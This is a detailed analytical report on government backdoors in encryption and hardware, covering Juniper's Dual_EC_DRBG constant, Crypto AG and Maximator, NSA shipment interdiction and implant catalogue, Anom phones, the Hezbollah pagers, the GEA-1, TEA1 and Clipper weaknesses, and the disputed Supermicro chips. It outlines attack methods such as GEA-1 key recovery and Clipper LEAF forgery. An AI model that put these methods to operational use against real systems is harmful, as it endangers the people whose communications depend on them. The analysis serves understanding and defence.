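In June 2020, three senators and 13 members of the House of Representatives asked Juniper how the generator had got into its products and how the generator's key had later changed, according to Law Street Media's *Congress Questions Juniper Networks About Firewall Vulnerability*. Juniper Networks (2020) replied in July that it believed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible. It said it relied heavily on NIST's standards and that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided by the use of Dual_EC_DRBG". Juniper did not explain in the letter how it had made its *Q*. Reuters reported that the company told Congress it had never investigated why it installed the generator.

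### The Maximator alliance

Crypto AG's owners also lost exclusive access, but in their case one owner, Germany's BND, shared it. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) revealed a signals intelligence alliance of that name, which Denmark, Sweden and Germany began in 1976. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. The BND gave its partners the algorithms of Crypto AG's rigged machines, and each partner worked out for itself how to break them.

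The knowledge spread further during the Falklands War of 1982. The Dutch could already read Argentina's naval and diplomatic messages, but GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, could not. According to one of Jacobs's sources, a Dutch specialist travelled to GCHQ and explained how the Argentine machines worked. A BND officer wrote that the British had got the method from the Americans. Jacobs suggests that GCHQ asked both the Dutch and the Americans, and that the Dutch answered first.

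Three independent Dutch sources and several documents support the alliance's existence and membership, but the details of its work often come from one person. *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) describes further evidence, a note handwritten by a BND employee and published in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* that July. An internal BND history also lists Denmark, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that learned the technical details of the weak machines but not who owned the company.

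The Americans did not always lead in computing either. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, sold a deliberately weakened cipher machine known unofficially as Beroflex. Breaking a message meant working through as many as 17 million systems of equations, too many for the general-purpose computers of the time. Philips designed a chip that could do it in about 40 minutes, and the Dutch sold a device built around it to the NSA and to their Maximator partners.

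### The argument for exclusive access

A government that plants a backdoor and expects to remain its only user is assuming, among other things, that outsiders cannot use the weakness without altering it. This assumption has held up well for Dual_EC_DRBG. The intruder replaced Juniper's *Q*, which someone who already knew its *d* would not have needed to do. The assumption was weaker for Crypto AG's ciphers.

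The holders must also keep the secret to themselves, and Maximator shows that they may choose to share it with friendly services. Even if those services count as part of "us", they had their own interests, and a larger group is more likely to reveal the secret. During the Falklands War, Argentina began changing its keys every hour instead of every three days. The usual explanation is that a British member of parliament had said publicly that GCHQ was reading Argentine messages.

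Another premise is that nobody can change the product so that a different secret works. That premise proved false at Juniper. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a member of Checkoway's team, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the attackers could build their own backdoor because "all of the hard work had already been done for them". Checkoway and colleagues argue that in a product without such a mechanism, an intruder would generally have to make many invasive changes and run a greater risk of discovery.

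The best reply is that, as far as anyone knows, no outsider has obtained the secret key *d* for the NSA's *Q* or for Juniper's. The intruder instead replaced Juniper's *Q*, which required the ability to edit Juniper's source code. Someone with that ability can plant almost anything, as the hidden password shows. On this view, the lesson is to protect source code better. Juniper similarly stated that the generator did not aid the intrusion.

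This is right about the break-in, but it understates what the intruder gained from the generator. The password required new code, and logging in with it left a record that the intruder would have had to delete. An eavesdropper could exploit the new *Q* without connecting to the device, and changing it took almost no new code. The original key still being safe also doesn't help a customer whose messages a foreign service has read.

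Another difficulty with the reply is that the public warning came three years after the change. Anyone who had been using Juniper's *d* would have lost access to each device that installed the altered software, yet Juniper said it had found the change in a review of its own code. Perhaps nobody ever had that *d*, in which case the affair shows how exclusive access can fail but is not an example of a service losing it. If a service did have *d*, it either missed the change or did not get customers warned for three years.

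Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA must now weigh the possible damage before it seeks a backdoor, and must arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary discovers and manipulates the backdoor. For a backdoor like Juniper's, the agency could check for tampering by comparing the *Q* in every new release with the one it expected.

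## Equipment altered between the factory and the buyer

The intruder at Juniper changed the company's source code, so every customer who installed the new release got the altered constant. An intelligence service that wants to spy on one customer can instead intercept that customer's order, a practice called interdiction. The NSA was doing this with network equipment by 2010, according to an internal newsletter that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in a book in May 2014.

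### Network equipment bound for Syria

The newsletter article, NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), outlines the procedure.

1. The agency identifies a shipment of servers, routers or similar equipment on its way to a target, and intercepts it.
2. It redirects the shipment to a secret location.
3. Employees of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, open the packages. A photo caption notes that they do this "carefully".
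4. At a "load station" they install a beacon, an implant that will contact the agency later.
5. They repack the equipment and send it on to its original destination.
6. Once the equipment is running in the target's network, the beacon calls the NSA's hidden servers. Operators use the connection to explore the network and break into more of it.

Schneier (2015) noted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that Greenwald's book left out the best example, which Der Spiegel published in January 2015. The NSA had altered devices that the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment was going to use in its internet backbone. After several months, a beacon contacted the NSA, and the operators discovered that the company's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. The NSA had never had access to that network before, and could now automatically copy records of who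 had phoned whom and from where. This led to call records from other networks in the region, and to a telephone switch that gave access to the calls themselves.

The procedure can be treated as documented, although the NSA has not confirmed it. The newsletter doesn't mention any failures, but staff newsletters tend to report successes. It also doesn't describe how the agency obtained the packages. Maass reports in *Core Secrets* that other NSA papers suggest undercover agents might have intercepted and altered some equipment in the field.

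### The implant catalogue

The practice first became public in December 2013, when Der Spiegel reported that American spies were intercepting computer deliveries (relayed by Associated Press, 2013). The magazine also published the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008), a catalogue of spying equipment with pages dated 2008 and 2009.

One entry, IRONCHEF, targeted a model of HP server. It combined a modified BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, with a small radio device added to the hardware. If the NSA's spying software disappeared from the server, operators could use the radio to get back in, find out why it had gone and reinstall it.

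COTTONMOUTH-I was a USB plug containing a tiny computer and a radio. It could load software onto a PC and provide a radio link to a network with no internet connection. Fifty units cost $1,015,000, or about $20,000 each.

RAGEMASTER was a $30 device that sat in the cable between a computer and its monitor and tapped the red part of the video signal. When agents pointed a radar beam at the cable, the reflection carried that signal, so they could reconstruct what was on the screen.

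The catalogue does not give the number of devices in use, and its remarks on availability vary a good deal.

| Item | Target | Installation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JETPLOW | Cisco firewalls | Over the internet, if another NSA implant was already there | "widely deployed" |
| FEEDTROUGH | Juniper NetScreen firewalls | Not stated | Deployed on "many target platforms" |
| GINSU | Desktop PCs | Interdiction, to add a circuit board | Released and deployed |
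| IRONCHEF | An HP server | Interdiction | Ready for immediate delivery |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | PCs with USB ports | Not stated | Expected in January 2009 |
| MONKEYCALENDAR | Mobile phone SIM cards | Card reader or over the air | Released but not deployed |

The entries that mention wide use don't mention interdiction. Transcend Media Service's *NSA's Secret Toolbox*, a reprint of one of Der Spiegel's articles, also distinguishes between tools that the NSA could install over the internet and tools that required it to intercept a delivery. JETPLOW's wide use is therefore weak evidence of how many shipments the NSA diverted. Diverting a shipment to install a tool may not have taken much skill, at least for some tools. According to the entry for DEITYBOUNCE, a BIOS implant for Dell servers, a non-technical person could install it with a USB stick.

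### Why testing another unit does not help

Interdiction needs no help from the vendor, whereas rigging Crypto AG's machines required control of the company, and getting Dual_EC_DRBG into Juniper's products required Juniper to put it there. Several American companies named in Der Spiegel's reports denied working with any government to weaken their products, according to eWeek's *Cisco, Dell, Others Push Back at NSA Spying*, and they may well have been telling the truth. The catalogue also listed implants for firewalls and routers made by Huawei, a Chinese company with strong reason to refuse to help, so avoiding American suppliers would not have been enough to keep a buyer safe.

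Interdiction also leaves the vendor's other units clean, so examining them doesn't reveal the alteration. When the Swiss police suspected Crypto AG, their experts could reasonably ask another country for one of its machines, because the company would have built the same weakness into every machine of that grade. Checkoway's team could study Juniper's backdoor in copies of the software. But a laboratory could take apart a hundred routers from the same production line as the Syrian ones and find nothing, because the only altered units were in Syria.

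An implant in one customer's router does not show that the manufacturer put it there, or even knew about it. Anyone investigating a suspected implant, such as those journalists alleged were on Supermicro's server boards, has to establish where the particular device had been.

Interdiction requires someone to handle every device. This makes it a poor method of mass surveillance when the targets are individual users, but not when the target is a telephone company. A few altered devices in Syria exposed the calls of many people who had not bought the equipment themselves.

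### Cisco's protest

One of the newsletter's photographs showed a box with Cisco's name on it. *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations* (Hesseldahl, 2014) pointed out that nobody had independently verified the pictures and that nobody was accusing Cisco of cooperating. The newsletter does not name the maker of the Syrian equipment.

Cisco argued in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy*, published the same week, that it obeyed American limits on where it could export and, in return, expected the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries. On 15 May 2014 its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Barack Obama, "We simply cannot operate this way" (quoted in Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). He asked for new rules of conduct to balance national security against the needs of global commerce.

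Cisco also changed how it delivered equipment to its most worried customers. In March 2015 its security chief, John Stewart, said the company shipped their orders to addresses with no connection to them. The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) quotes him as saying an agency that didn't know where a router was going would "have to target all of them". Some customers preferred to drive to a distributor and collect the equipment themselves.

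A false address helps only if the service finds shipments by their delivery labels. If it has broken into the customer's email or the vendor's order system, it can find the false address there. Stewart did not claim the method was foolproof. Cisco had no control over a box once a courier had it, though he thought the risk was low for most customers.

Cisco had inspected some of its routers for spy chips and found none. Asked whether the company had ever identified strange hardware in its products, Stewart replied that it could not have, because only the NSA would know for certain, according to CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* (2015). His answer is surprising because a manufacturer has the design drawings and should be able to recognise an extra chip. But altered firmware would be harder to spot, and Cisco would have needed to inspect the routers that had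 been altered.

### Lost sales and the government's defence

The evidence that spying reduced Cisco's sales mostly concerns the wrong period. In the quarter that ended in October 2013, Cisco's orders fell by 30% in Russia, 25% in Brazil and 18% in China from a year earlier. Quartz's *Cisco's disastrous quarter shows how NSA spying could freeze US companies out* connected the fall to anger over the NSA and noted that Brazil and Russia had both announced plans to limit the agency's reach.

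Cisco's executives were more cautious at the time. Chambers called the NSA affair a factor in China but not the main one across emerging markets, and his head of sales said it had no "material impact", though it was making customers hesitate. TahawulTech's *Cisco issues grim forecast after falling short in emerging markets* also reports that orders fell by 18% in Mexico and India, the same as in China, and that Cisco was replacing some of its main products. These facts support the executives' explanation. Customers also could not have been reacting to interdiction, because Der Spiegel did not reveal it until December. The figures therefore don't measure what the intercepted shipments cost the company.

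The US government defended its operations in general terms and never discussed the shipments. NSA's *Statement in Response to Press Allegations* (2014), issued in March about reports of mass hacking, called the agency's operations "lawful and appropriate" and "as tailored as feasible". After Greenwald's book came out, the agency said in a statement quoted by Vator that it acted only against "valid foreign intelligence targets" and would not comment on specific activities.

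The newsletter supports part of this defence. It describes shipments to chosen targets, and interdiction is far more selective than weakening a standard that everybody uses. But the altered devices also carried the calls of people the NSA had not chosen. A telephone company can be a valid target under American law even if most of its subscribers are of no intelligence interest. The operation's legality in the United States also does little to reassure foreign customers, because American law permits the NSA to spy on them.

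### Anom and the Lebanese pagers

An agency that supplies the equipment itself does not need to intercept it on the way to the buyer. The FBI did this with Anom, a brand of encrypted phone for criminals. After American authorities shut down a rival supplier, Phantom Secure, in 2018, a developer working on Anom offered it to the FBI. With the Australian police, the FBI arranged for the phones to send an extra copy of every message to a server that investigators could read. Criminals then sold the phones to one another, believing the phones were safe from the police. By the time the operation ended in June 2021, there were more than 12,000 phones in over 100 countries, according to the US Department of Justice, and investigators had collected about 27 million messages.

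Thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded on 17 September 2024, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed more than 30 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation.

Some early accounts assumed that Israeli agents had tampered with a shipment of pagers. Later reporting suggested an operation closer to Crypto AG, with an intelligence service behind the manufacturer. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. The *New York Times* reported that this firm was a front for Israeli intelligence. The explosive was inside the battery, so it was part of the product from the start.

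Both operations gave the service complete control of the design, but every customer received a device containing the evidence. Anyone who took apart a single Anom phone or pager could, in principle, have exposed the whole operation. According to Reuters, Hezbollah checked the pagers with airport security scanners, which did not raise an alarm. The scanners were the wrong equipment for the job. Cisco had suitable equipment but may have examined routers that had not been altered.

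### Seals, inspections and certificates

Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* lists the company's protections against tampering, including tamper-resistant packaging, tracking during transport, anti-counterfeiting chips and a permanent identity that Cisco gives each device during testing.

A seal can reveal careless tampering, but an intact seal is weaker evidence that nobody opened the box. A service that can build a radio into a USB plug can probably also copy a seal, and according to Greenwald's account, the NSA put new factory seals on the boxes it had opened. A seal is more useful if it has a random pattern that is hard to reproduce and the vendor sends the buyer a photograph of it separately. Even then, it can reveal only tampering that happens after the vendor applies it. Tracking the shipment can reveal an unexplained stop, but customs inspections and missed flights cause those too.

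Buyers can also open the device and compare it with another one, preferably bought anonymously somewhere else. A second unit is useful only in this situation, because the buyer is looking for differences between the two. The comparison should reveal an added circuit board like GINSU's. It would probably miss RAGEMASTER unless somebody cut open the video cable, and it would not reveal altered firmware.

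Cisco recommends monitoring the network for unexpected traffic, which could catch a beacon when it contacts its operator. But the Syrian beacon took several months to make contact, and an implant with its own radio doesn't need to use the buyer's network.

Identity certificates are the strongest check on the chip itself. A counterfeit H100 without a key certified by Nvidia would fail attestation, and altered firmware should produce the wrong measurements. A server that measures its BIOS in the same way should also reveal a change like IRONCHEF's, as long as the measuring component is intact and the buyer gets the correct values from a trustworthy source.

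The certificate does not cover the rest of the machine, so some computer makers also sign a list of the components they installed. When the machine arrives, the buyer's software compares the list with the components it detects. This check would catch a swapped network card, but not a device that never identifies itself to the computer, such as a cable tap or the location trackers that American authorities have reportedly hidden in some shipments of AI servers.

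A valid certificate also doesn't prove that a chip's private key is still secret. If an intelligence service managed to extract the key while it had the machine, it could put the original chip back and sign false reports on its own computer. The buyer would find a genuine chip with a valid certificate, which the vendor would have no reason to revoke.

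## Ciphers weakened to satisfy export rules, and access that governments declared

Governments have also weakened commercial encryption by law. In the 1990s many countries restricted the export of strong encryption, so manufacturers often had to sell weaker versions abroad. Buyers of secretly sabotaged products, such as Crypto AG's, know about neither the government's involvement nor the weakness. An export rule is public, but its effect on a particular product may be secret. When a government declares its access, as the United States did with the Clipper chip in 1993, buyers can know about both the government's involvement and the weakness.

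### GEA-1 and the missing 24 bits

GEA-1 encrypted data between phones and base stations on GPRS, the network on which many people first used mobile internet. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed the cipher in 1998 and kept it secret. It has a 64-bit key, so an attacker should have to try up to 2⁶⁴ possibilities. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source. Their 2021 paper, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, describes an attack that takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, nearly 17 million times fewer than 2⁶⁴.

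Like Crypto AG's H-460, GEA-1 makes its keystream from shift registers. Its three registers, A, B and C, have 31, 32 and 33 cells, and the cipher adds their outputs. To start, it scrambles the key into a 64-bit string and uses that string to fill all three registers. A and C have 64 cells between them, so they should have about 2⁶⁴ possible joint starting states, but they have only 2⁴⁰. Each register looks normal by itself, so somebody has to examine A and C together to see the loss.

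1. The attacker computes B's output for all 2³² of its starting states and sorts the results into a table of 44.5 gibibytes. One table works for every key.
2. The attacker records an encrypted connection and works out 65 bits of keystream from predictable parts of the messages, such as their headers.
3. For each of the 2⁴⁰ joint starting states of A and C, the attacker subtracts their output from the keystream. If the guess is right, the remainder is B's output, which is in the table.
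4. The three starting states reveal the 64-bit string, and the attacker runs the scrambling backwards to get the key.

On four 64-core processors, building the table took 30 minutes and finding each key took about 25.

To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers generated a million random pairs of feedback rules for A and C. In 998,027 cases the registers lost fewer than five bits, and no pair lost more than nine, whereas GEA-1 loses 24. Each additional bit of loss was roughly a quarter as common as the one before. If that pattern continued, a loss of 24 bits would occur about once in 200 trillion designs. The designers almost certainly did not choose GEA-1's rules at random, but the experiment cannot show why they chose them.

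ETSI's own 1998 report suggests that export rules were the reason. The cipher had to be "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions" and as strong as those restrictions allowed, but the report did not give a limit in bits. Beierle and colleagues point to a French decree of the same year that relaxed the rules for ciphers an attacker could search in 2⁴⁰ trials. That number matches GEA-1's strength, but the exemption covered use and import, not export, and a separate one covered civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption. The successor, GEA-2, is better evidence. ETSI designed it about a year later, after export rules had eased. It lacks GEA-1's flaw, and the researchers estimated that breaking it would take about four months on the same computers. In 2021 an ETSI spokesperson told the news site Motherboard that export regulations had limited GEA-1's strength.

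The weakness outlasted the export rules. ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but every phone the researchers tested still accepted it, including the iPhone XR of 2018. On networks with the older form of authentication, an attacker with a fake base station could make a phone reuse its previous key with GEA-1. The attacker could then recover that key and decrypt traffic recorded earlier, even if the phone had encrypted it with a stronger cipher. The industry added a certification test in 2021 to check that phones do not support GEA-1, and Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reported that ETSI had decided to drop GEA-2 from future phones too.

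### TEA1, an 80-bit key cut to 32

TETRA is a radio standard from 1995. Most of the world's police forces use it, though not those in the United States, and so do armies, railways, pipelines and power companies. ETSI provided four secret ciphers. TEA2 was for European emergency services, and TEA3 was for emergency services in other countries that qualified. TEA1 was for general use, including by industrial companies and the police of countries such as Iran. TEA4 was also for general use, but hardly anyone adopted it. Crypto AG's owners had graded their customers in a similar way, but ETSI did not hide that it had different ciphers.

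All four ciphers take an 80-bit key. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) showed that TEA1 compresses this key to 32 bits and uses only the compressed version. The researchers, who work for the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, searched all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible compressed keys in 52 seconds on one Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card. At the same speed, an 80-bit search would take about 460 million years. The attacker only has to listen to radio traffic, and can also use old recordings. An attacker who finds the compressed keys for three radio channels can also reconstruct the full 80-bit key in about seven minutes, and that key works across the whole network.

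Crypto Museum reports that Philips Crypto, in Eindhoven, developed TEA1 for ETSI in 1996 and 1997. The weakness is obvious to anyone who reads the design, but the public learned of it about 26 years later. ETSI showed the design only to approved parties who signed a non-disclosure agreement, and manufacturers had to protect their products against reverse engineering.

In the Motorola radio that the researchers bought, the ciphers ran inside an enclave, which hid them, including the weak one, from the radio's owner. The team used a flaw in the radio's modem interface to run its own code on the main processor. It then repeatedly gave the enclave data to decrypt and measured how much longer each attempt took when part of a lookup table was missing from the processor's fast memory. The team used these timings to recover the key that protected the ciphers.

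A team at Ruhr University Bochum had already obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) mentions a leaked 2006 diplomatic cable about American objections to the sale of Italian TETRA radios to Iran. The cable described the radios' encryption as "less than 40-bits", so at least some officials knew roughly how weak it was.

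Secrecy also made it hard to settle suspicions about TEA3. One of its lookup tables gives the same output for two different inputs, which designers normally avoid. An unnamed cryptographer told the journalist Kim Zetter that this "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor". Gregor Leander, who helped break GEA-1, thought the table was badly made but could find no way to exploit it. Nobody has shown an attack on TEA3 like the one on TEA1, and the researchers thought a single flipped bit might have caused the duplicate output.

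### The dispute over the word

Midnight Blue called the reduction in TEA1 a backdoor. ETSI (2023) rejected the term, saying that it had specified TETRA's security with national security agencies and that export regulations determined the strength of the encryption. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, says in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that a key with 80 bits of entropy "wouldn't be exportable."

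When Zetter asked why ETSI had not told users about the reduction, Murgatroyd said the algorithms were private. An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers knew and could have advised their customers. According to Crypto Museum, one of TEA1's developers said the reduction was in ETSI's specification and clearly visible in the code. Together with Murgatroyd's confirmation, this evidence is enough to treat the deliberate weakening of TEA1 as documented.

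The purpose of the weakness is less clear. Schneier wrote in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* that intelligence agencies had apparently weakened the cipher to make eavesdropping easy. Murgatroyd says government authorities helped with the design, but no public document shows who chose 32 bits. The export and eavesdropping explanations may overlap, since governments restricted encryption exports partly to keep foreign communications readable.

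Murgatroyd also assumed that 32 bits had been enough 25 years earlier, which is hard to accept. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. There are 256 times fewer 32-bit keys, so a similar search for one would have taken about a minute.

ETSI initially kept TEA1's replacements secret too, which Murgatroyd attributed to strong recommendations from governments. It later decided to publish the TETRA ciphers, but only after Midnight Blue had reverse-engineered them, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

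### The recommended remedy

In 2023 ETSI advised TEA1's users to add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message from one radio to another. Two years later the same Dutch researchers examined one such product, taken from a Sepura radio. Zetter (2025) reports in *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* that it starts with a 128-bit key but reduces it to 56 bits. A 56-bit key is far harder to find by brute force than TEA1's 32-bit key, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine that found one in less than three days.

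The Critical Communications Association (TCCA), an industry body that works closely with ETSI, produced the underlying design. The researchers found that an attacker could also insert false voice traffic or replay old messages, and that these flaws affected everyone who used the TCCA's scheme. The shortened key, by contrast, was in only some radios.

According to a leaked Sepura bulletin from 2006, the factory would set the key length to 128, 64 or 56 bits, subject to export rules. Murgatroyd expected government buyers to know what they were getting. Jos Wetzels, one of the researchers, doubted that non-Western governments would knowingly spend millions of dollars on 56-bit security. His team found that some manufacturers mentioned reduced keys in brochures, others only in internal communications, and others not at all. No public evidence shows what Sepura told any particular customer.

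### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Companies could choose whether to use it. The government said openly that officials with legal authority would be able to decrypt the calls using copies of the keys deposited with third parties, an arrangement called key escrow.

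1. Each chip had an identification number and a permanent key. NIST and an office of the Treasury Department each held one component of that key, and neither component was useful alone.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key.
3. The sending chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key. It added its identification number and a 16-bit checksum, then encrypted the whole package with a key common to all Clipper chips. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which the chip sent along with the call.
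4. Investigators who tapped the line could open the LEAF with the common key, read the identification number and request the two components. These let them recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

A receiving chip would decrypt only traffic that came with a valid LEAF, so a caller could not leave it out. But in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that this check was too weak. The receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it relied on the checksum, which had only 65,536 possible values. A sender could test random LEAFs on their own chip until one passed, which took Blaze's test device about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip would accept the forged LEAF, but investigators would find in it a meaningless identification number and no usable key.

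A 42-minute delay was impractical for a telephone call but could be acceptable for email or stored files. The flaw let users keep the NSA's cipher while evading the government's access, but it did not help outsiders read anyone's messages.

Civil liberties groups feared that officials would abuse the stored keys or that someone would steal them. Cryptographers could not examine Skipjack freely because it was classified. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy telephones whose keys the American government held. Criminals could still use encryption without escrow, so many opponents expected the government to ban it eventually. The administration replied that strong encryption without escrow would defeat lawful wiretaps, and that dividing each key between two agencies would limit abuse.

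Few people outside the government bought the telephones, and the project had effectively ended by 1996. Customers could refuse Clipper because they knew about the government's access, whereas GEA-1's users had no comparable choice. Proposals for location checks in exported AI chips have since met some of the same objections.

### A public rule with a hidden effect

The export version of Lotus Notes combined an export limit with declared access. The NSA received 24 of the 64 bits in each key and had to search for the other 40, while everyone else had to search for all 64.

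| Product | Key length in bits | Bits left to search | What a buyer could learn at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 | 40 | The cipher had to be exportable |
| TEA1 | 80 | 32 | Export controls applied, and other ciphers existed for other users |
| Sepura's reduced version | 128 | 56 | Unclear |
| Lotus Notes, export version | 64 | 40 for the NSA, 64 for others | The arrangement, from technical documentation |
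| Clipper | 80 | None with both escrowed components, 80 otherwise | The government's access, but not the cipher's design |

The export rules that required TEA1 to be weakened were public, but the weakness itself was not. ETSI argues that this was not a backdoor, because the designers were following those rules and the manufacturers knew about the reduction in strength. Murgatroyd adds that buyers should have inferred from the existence of several TETRA ciphers that they were not equally secure. TEA1 also has no special key reserved for a government, so anyone who knows the design can exploit the weakness.

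One argument for calling TEA1 a backdoor is that buyers could be unaware of its reduced key. A customer who read "80-bit key" could not learn from an export law that this radio used only 32 bits, and because the cipher was secret, no one could check. For any buyer who had not been told, TEA1 therefore fits Thomas and Francillon's definition of a backdoor, with knowledge of the reduction as the secret that gave access.

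The second answer is more convincing, because a legal reason for weakening a product does not inform the person who buys it. Oddly, this means the same cipher would contain a backdoor if the radio's manufacturer did not disclose the reduction, but only a disclosed weakness if the manufacturer mentioned it in a brochure. But the two buyers would be in different positions, since only the one who was told would know to add more protection. ETSI has not said that export rules required it to hide the effective key length, and Lotus had described its own reduction while selling under similar rules.

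## The disputed Supermicro implants, and how to judge a hardware allegation

Researchers have published GEA-1 and TEA1, so anyone who doubts that those ciphers are weak can repeat the attacks. Outsiders have not been able to test the best-known accusation about server hardware in this way. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian server company, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, so the claim remains an allegation.

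### What Bloomberg reported in 2018 and 2021

The security researcher Trammell Hudson went through the article's main claims in his talk that December, *Modchips of the State*. The article said Amazon's testers had found a microchip that was not part of the board's design, disguised as a signal conditioning coupler, a small and unremarkable component. It said the chip was connected to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer that lets administrators restart a server or reinstall its operating system remotely, and that on some boards the chip was between the layers of the circuit board. It also said Apple had independently found malicious chips, told the FBI and cut its ties with Supermicro.

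Amazon's boards were in servers that Supermicro had made for Elemental Technologies, which Amazon bought in 2015. *The China SuperMicro Hack* (Weaver, 2018) recounts the article's claim that agents of the Chinese army bribed, threatened or cajoled at least four subcontractors' factories in China into changing the boards. The article put the number of affected companies at almost 30 but named only Apple and Amazon.

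Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources, including six from the national security world, two inside Amazon's cloud business and three senior insiders at Apple. In a statement that Fortune (2018) printed, Bloomberg said the 17 had "confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". Readers can't tell from this wording how many of them knew about the chips and how many confirmed only some other part of the story. Five days after the first article, Bloomberg published a second with a named source, Yossi Appleboum. He said the security company he ran had found an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server at an American telecommunications company, which he did not name.

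Bloomberg reported three more incidents on 12 February 2021 (summarised in Vumetric, 2021). In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machine. In 2014 Intel discovered that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that fetched malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers. Only the 2015 incident needed an added chip, since the other two could have been attacks on firmware and on an update service, which are much more common than added chips.

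According to the extract quoted by Schneier (2021) in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, the new article cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials and described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012. Bloomberg did not report how the investigation ended. Hackett (2021) noted in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* that the article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and mentioned Apple and Amazon only to say that they had demanded retractions. Bloomberg has never retracted the original article.

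### Denials and an unpublished audit

These denials were specific, unlike many corporate denials of embarrassing stories. Apple (2018) stated that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. It also said that Topsy, a search company it owned, had used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not the reported 7,000. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and concluded that the infection was accidental.

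Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was equally direct in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, denying that the company had ever found modified hardware in an Elemental or Amazon system or taken part in a government investigation. Bloomberg had reported that Amazon found the chips in a Beijing data centre and sold off the hardware there. AWS answered that its Chinese partner had owned the data centre from the start, and that new Chinese regulations required the transfer of equipment. Supermicro said it had never found a malicious chip or heard of one from a customer.

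Government statements varied in strength. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies. Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, had seen no evidence of Chinese tampering with Supermicro's boards. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told a Senate hearing, "Be careful what you read," but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On the same day, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that government investigators had found nothing to support the story, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’ regardless of Bloomberg story*. In 2021 the NSA told Bloomberg that it stood by its earlier comments and "cannot confirm" that the newly reported incident ever occurred (quoted in Supermicro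 2021). An agency could truthfully say that whether it knew nothing about an event or did not want to discuss it.

Supermicro also hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its motherboards, including the type in Bloomberg's illustration and boards that the named customers had bought. Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". Menn (2018) reported in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* that, according to an unnamed source, the firm was Nardello & Co. and had also checked software and design files. Supermicro published neither the firm's name nor its report. Engadget (2018) pointed out that an attacker could have altered individual machines instead of whole batches.

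River Loop Security (2018), which had no such contract, took apart some Supermicro boards. Without the official circuit diagrams, its engineers traced the connections by hand, X-rayed the layers for buried parts and compared the contents of the memory chips with published firmware. They found no suspicious chips, but cautioned that one clean board doesn't guarantee that later boards from the same production line are clean.

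These examinations are still better evidence than they would be if the allegation were interdiction, which leaves the factory's other units clean. Bloomberg described factory tampering on thousands of machines. A board factory usually does not know which customer will get which board, so altered boards should have turned up among other buyers too, unless Supermicro made them to order for one customer, which it sometimes did.

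### How a small part could take over a server

When a server gets power, its baseboard management controller (BMC) loads its own software over a few thin wires from a memory chip centimetres away. The BMC can then restart the machine, replace its operating system and, on many boards, read its main memory. Anyone who changes the data on those wires can therefore take control of the server.

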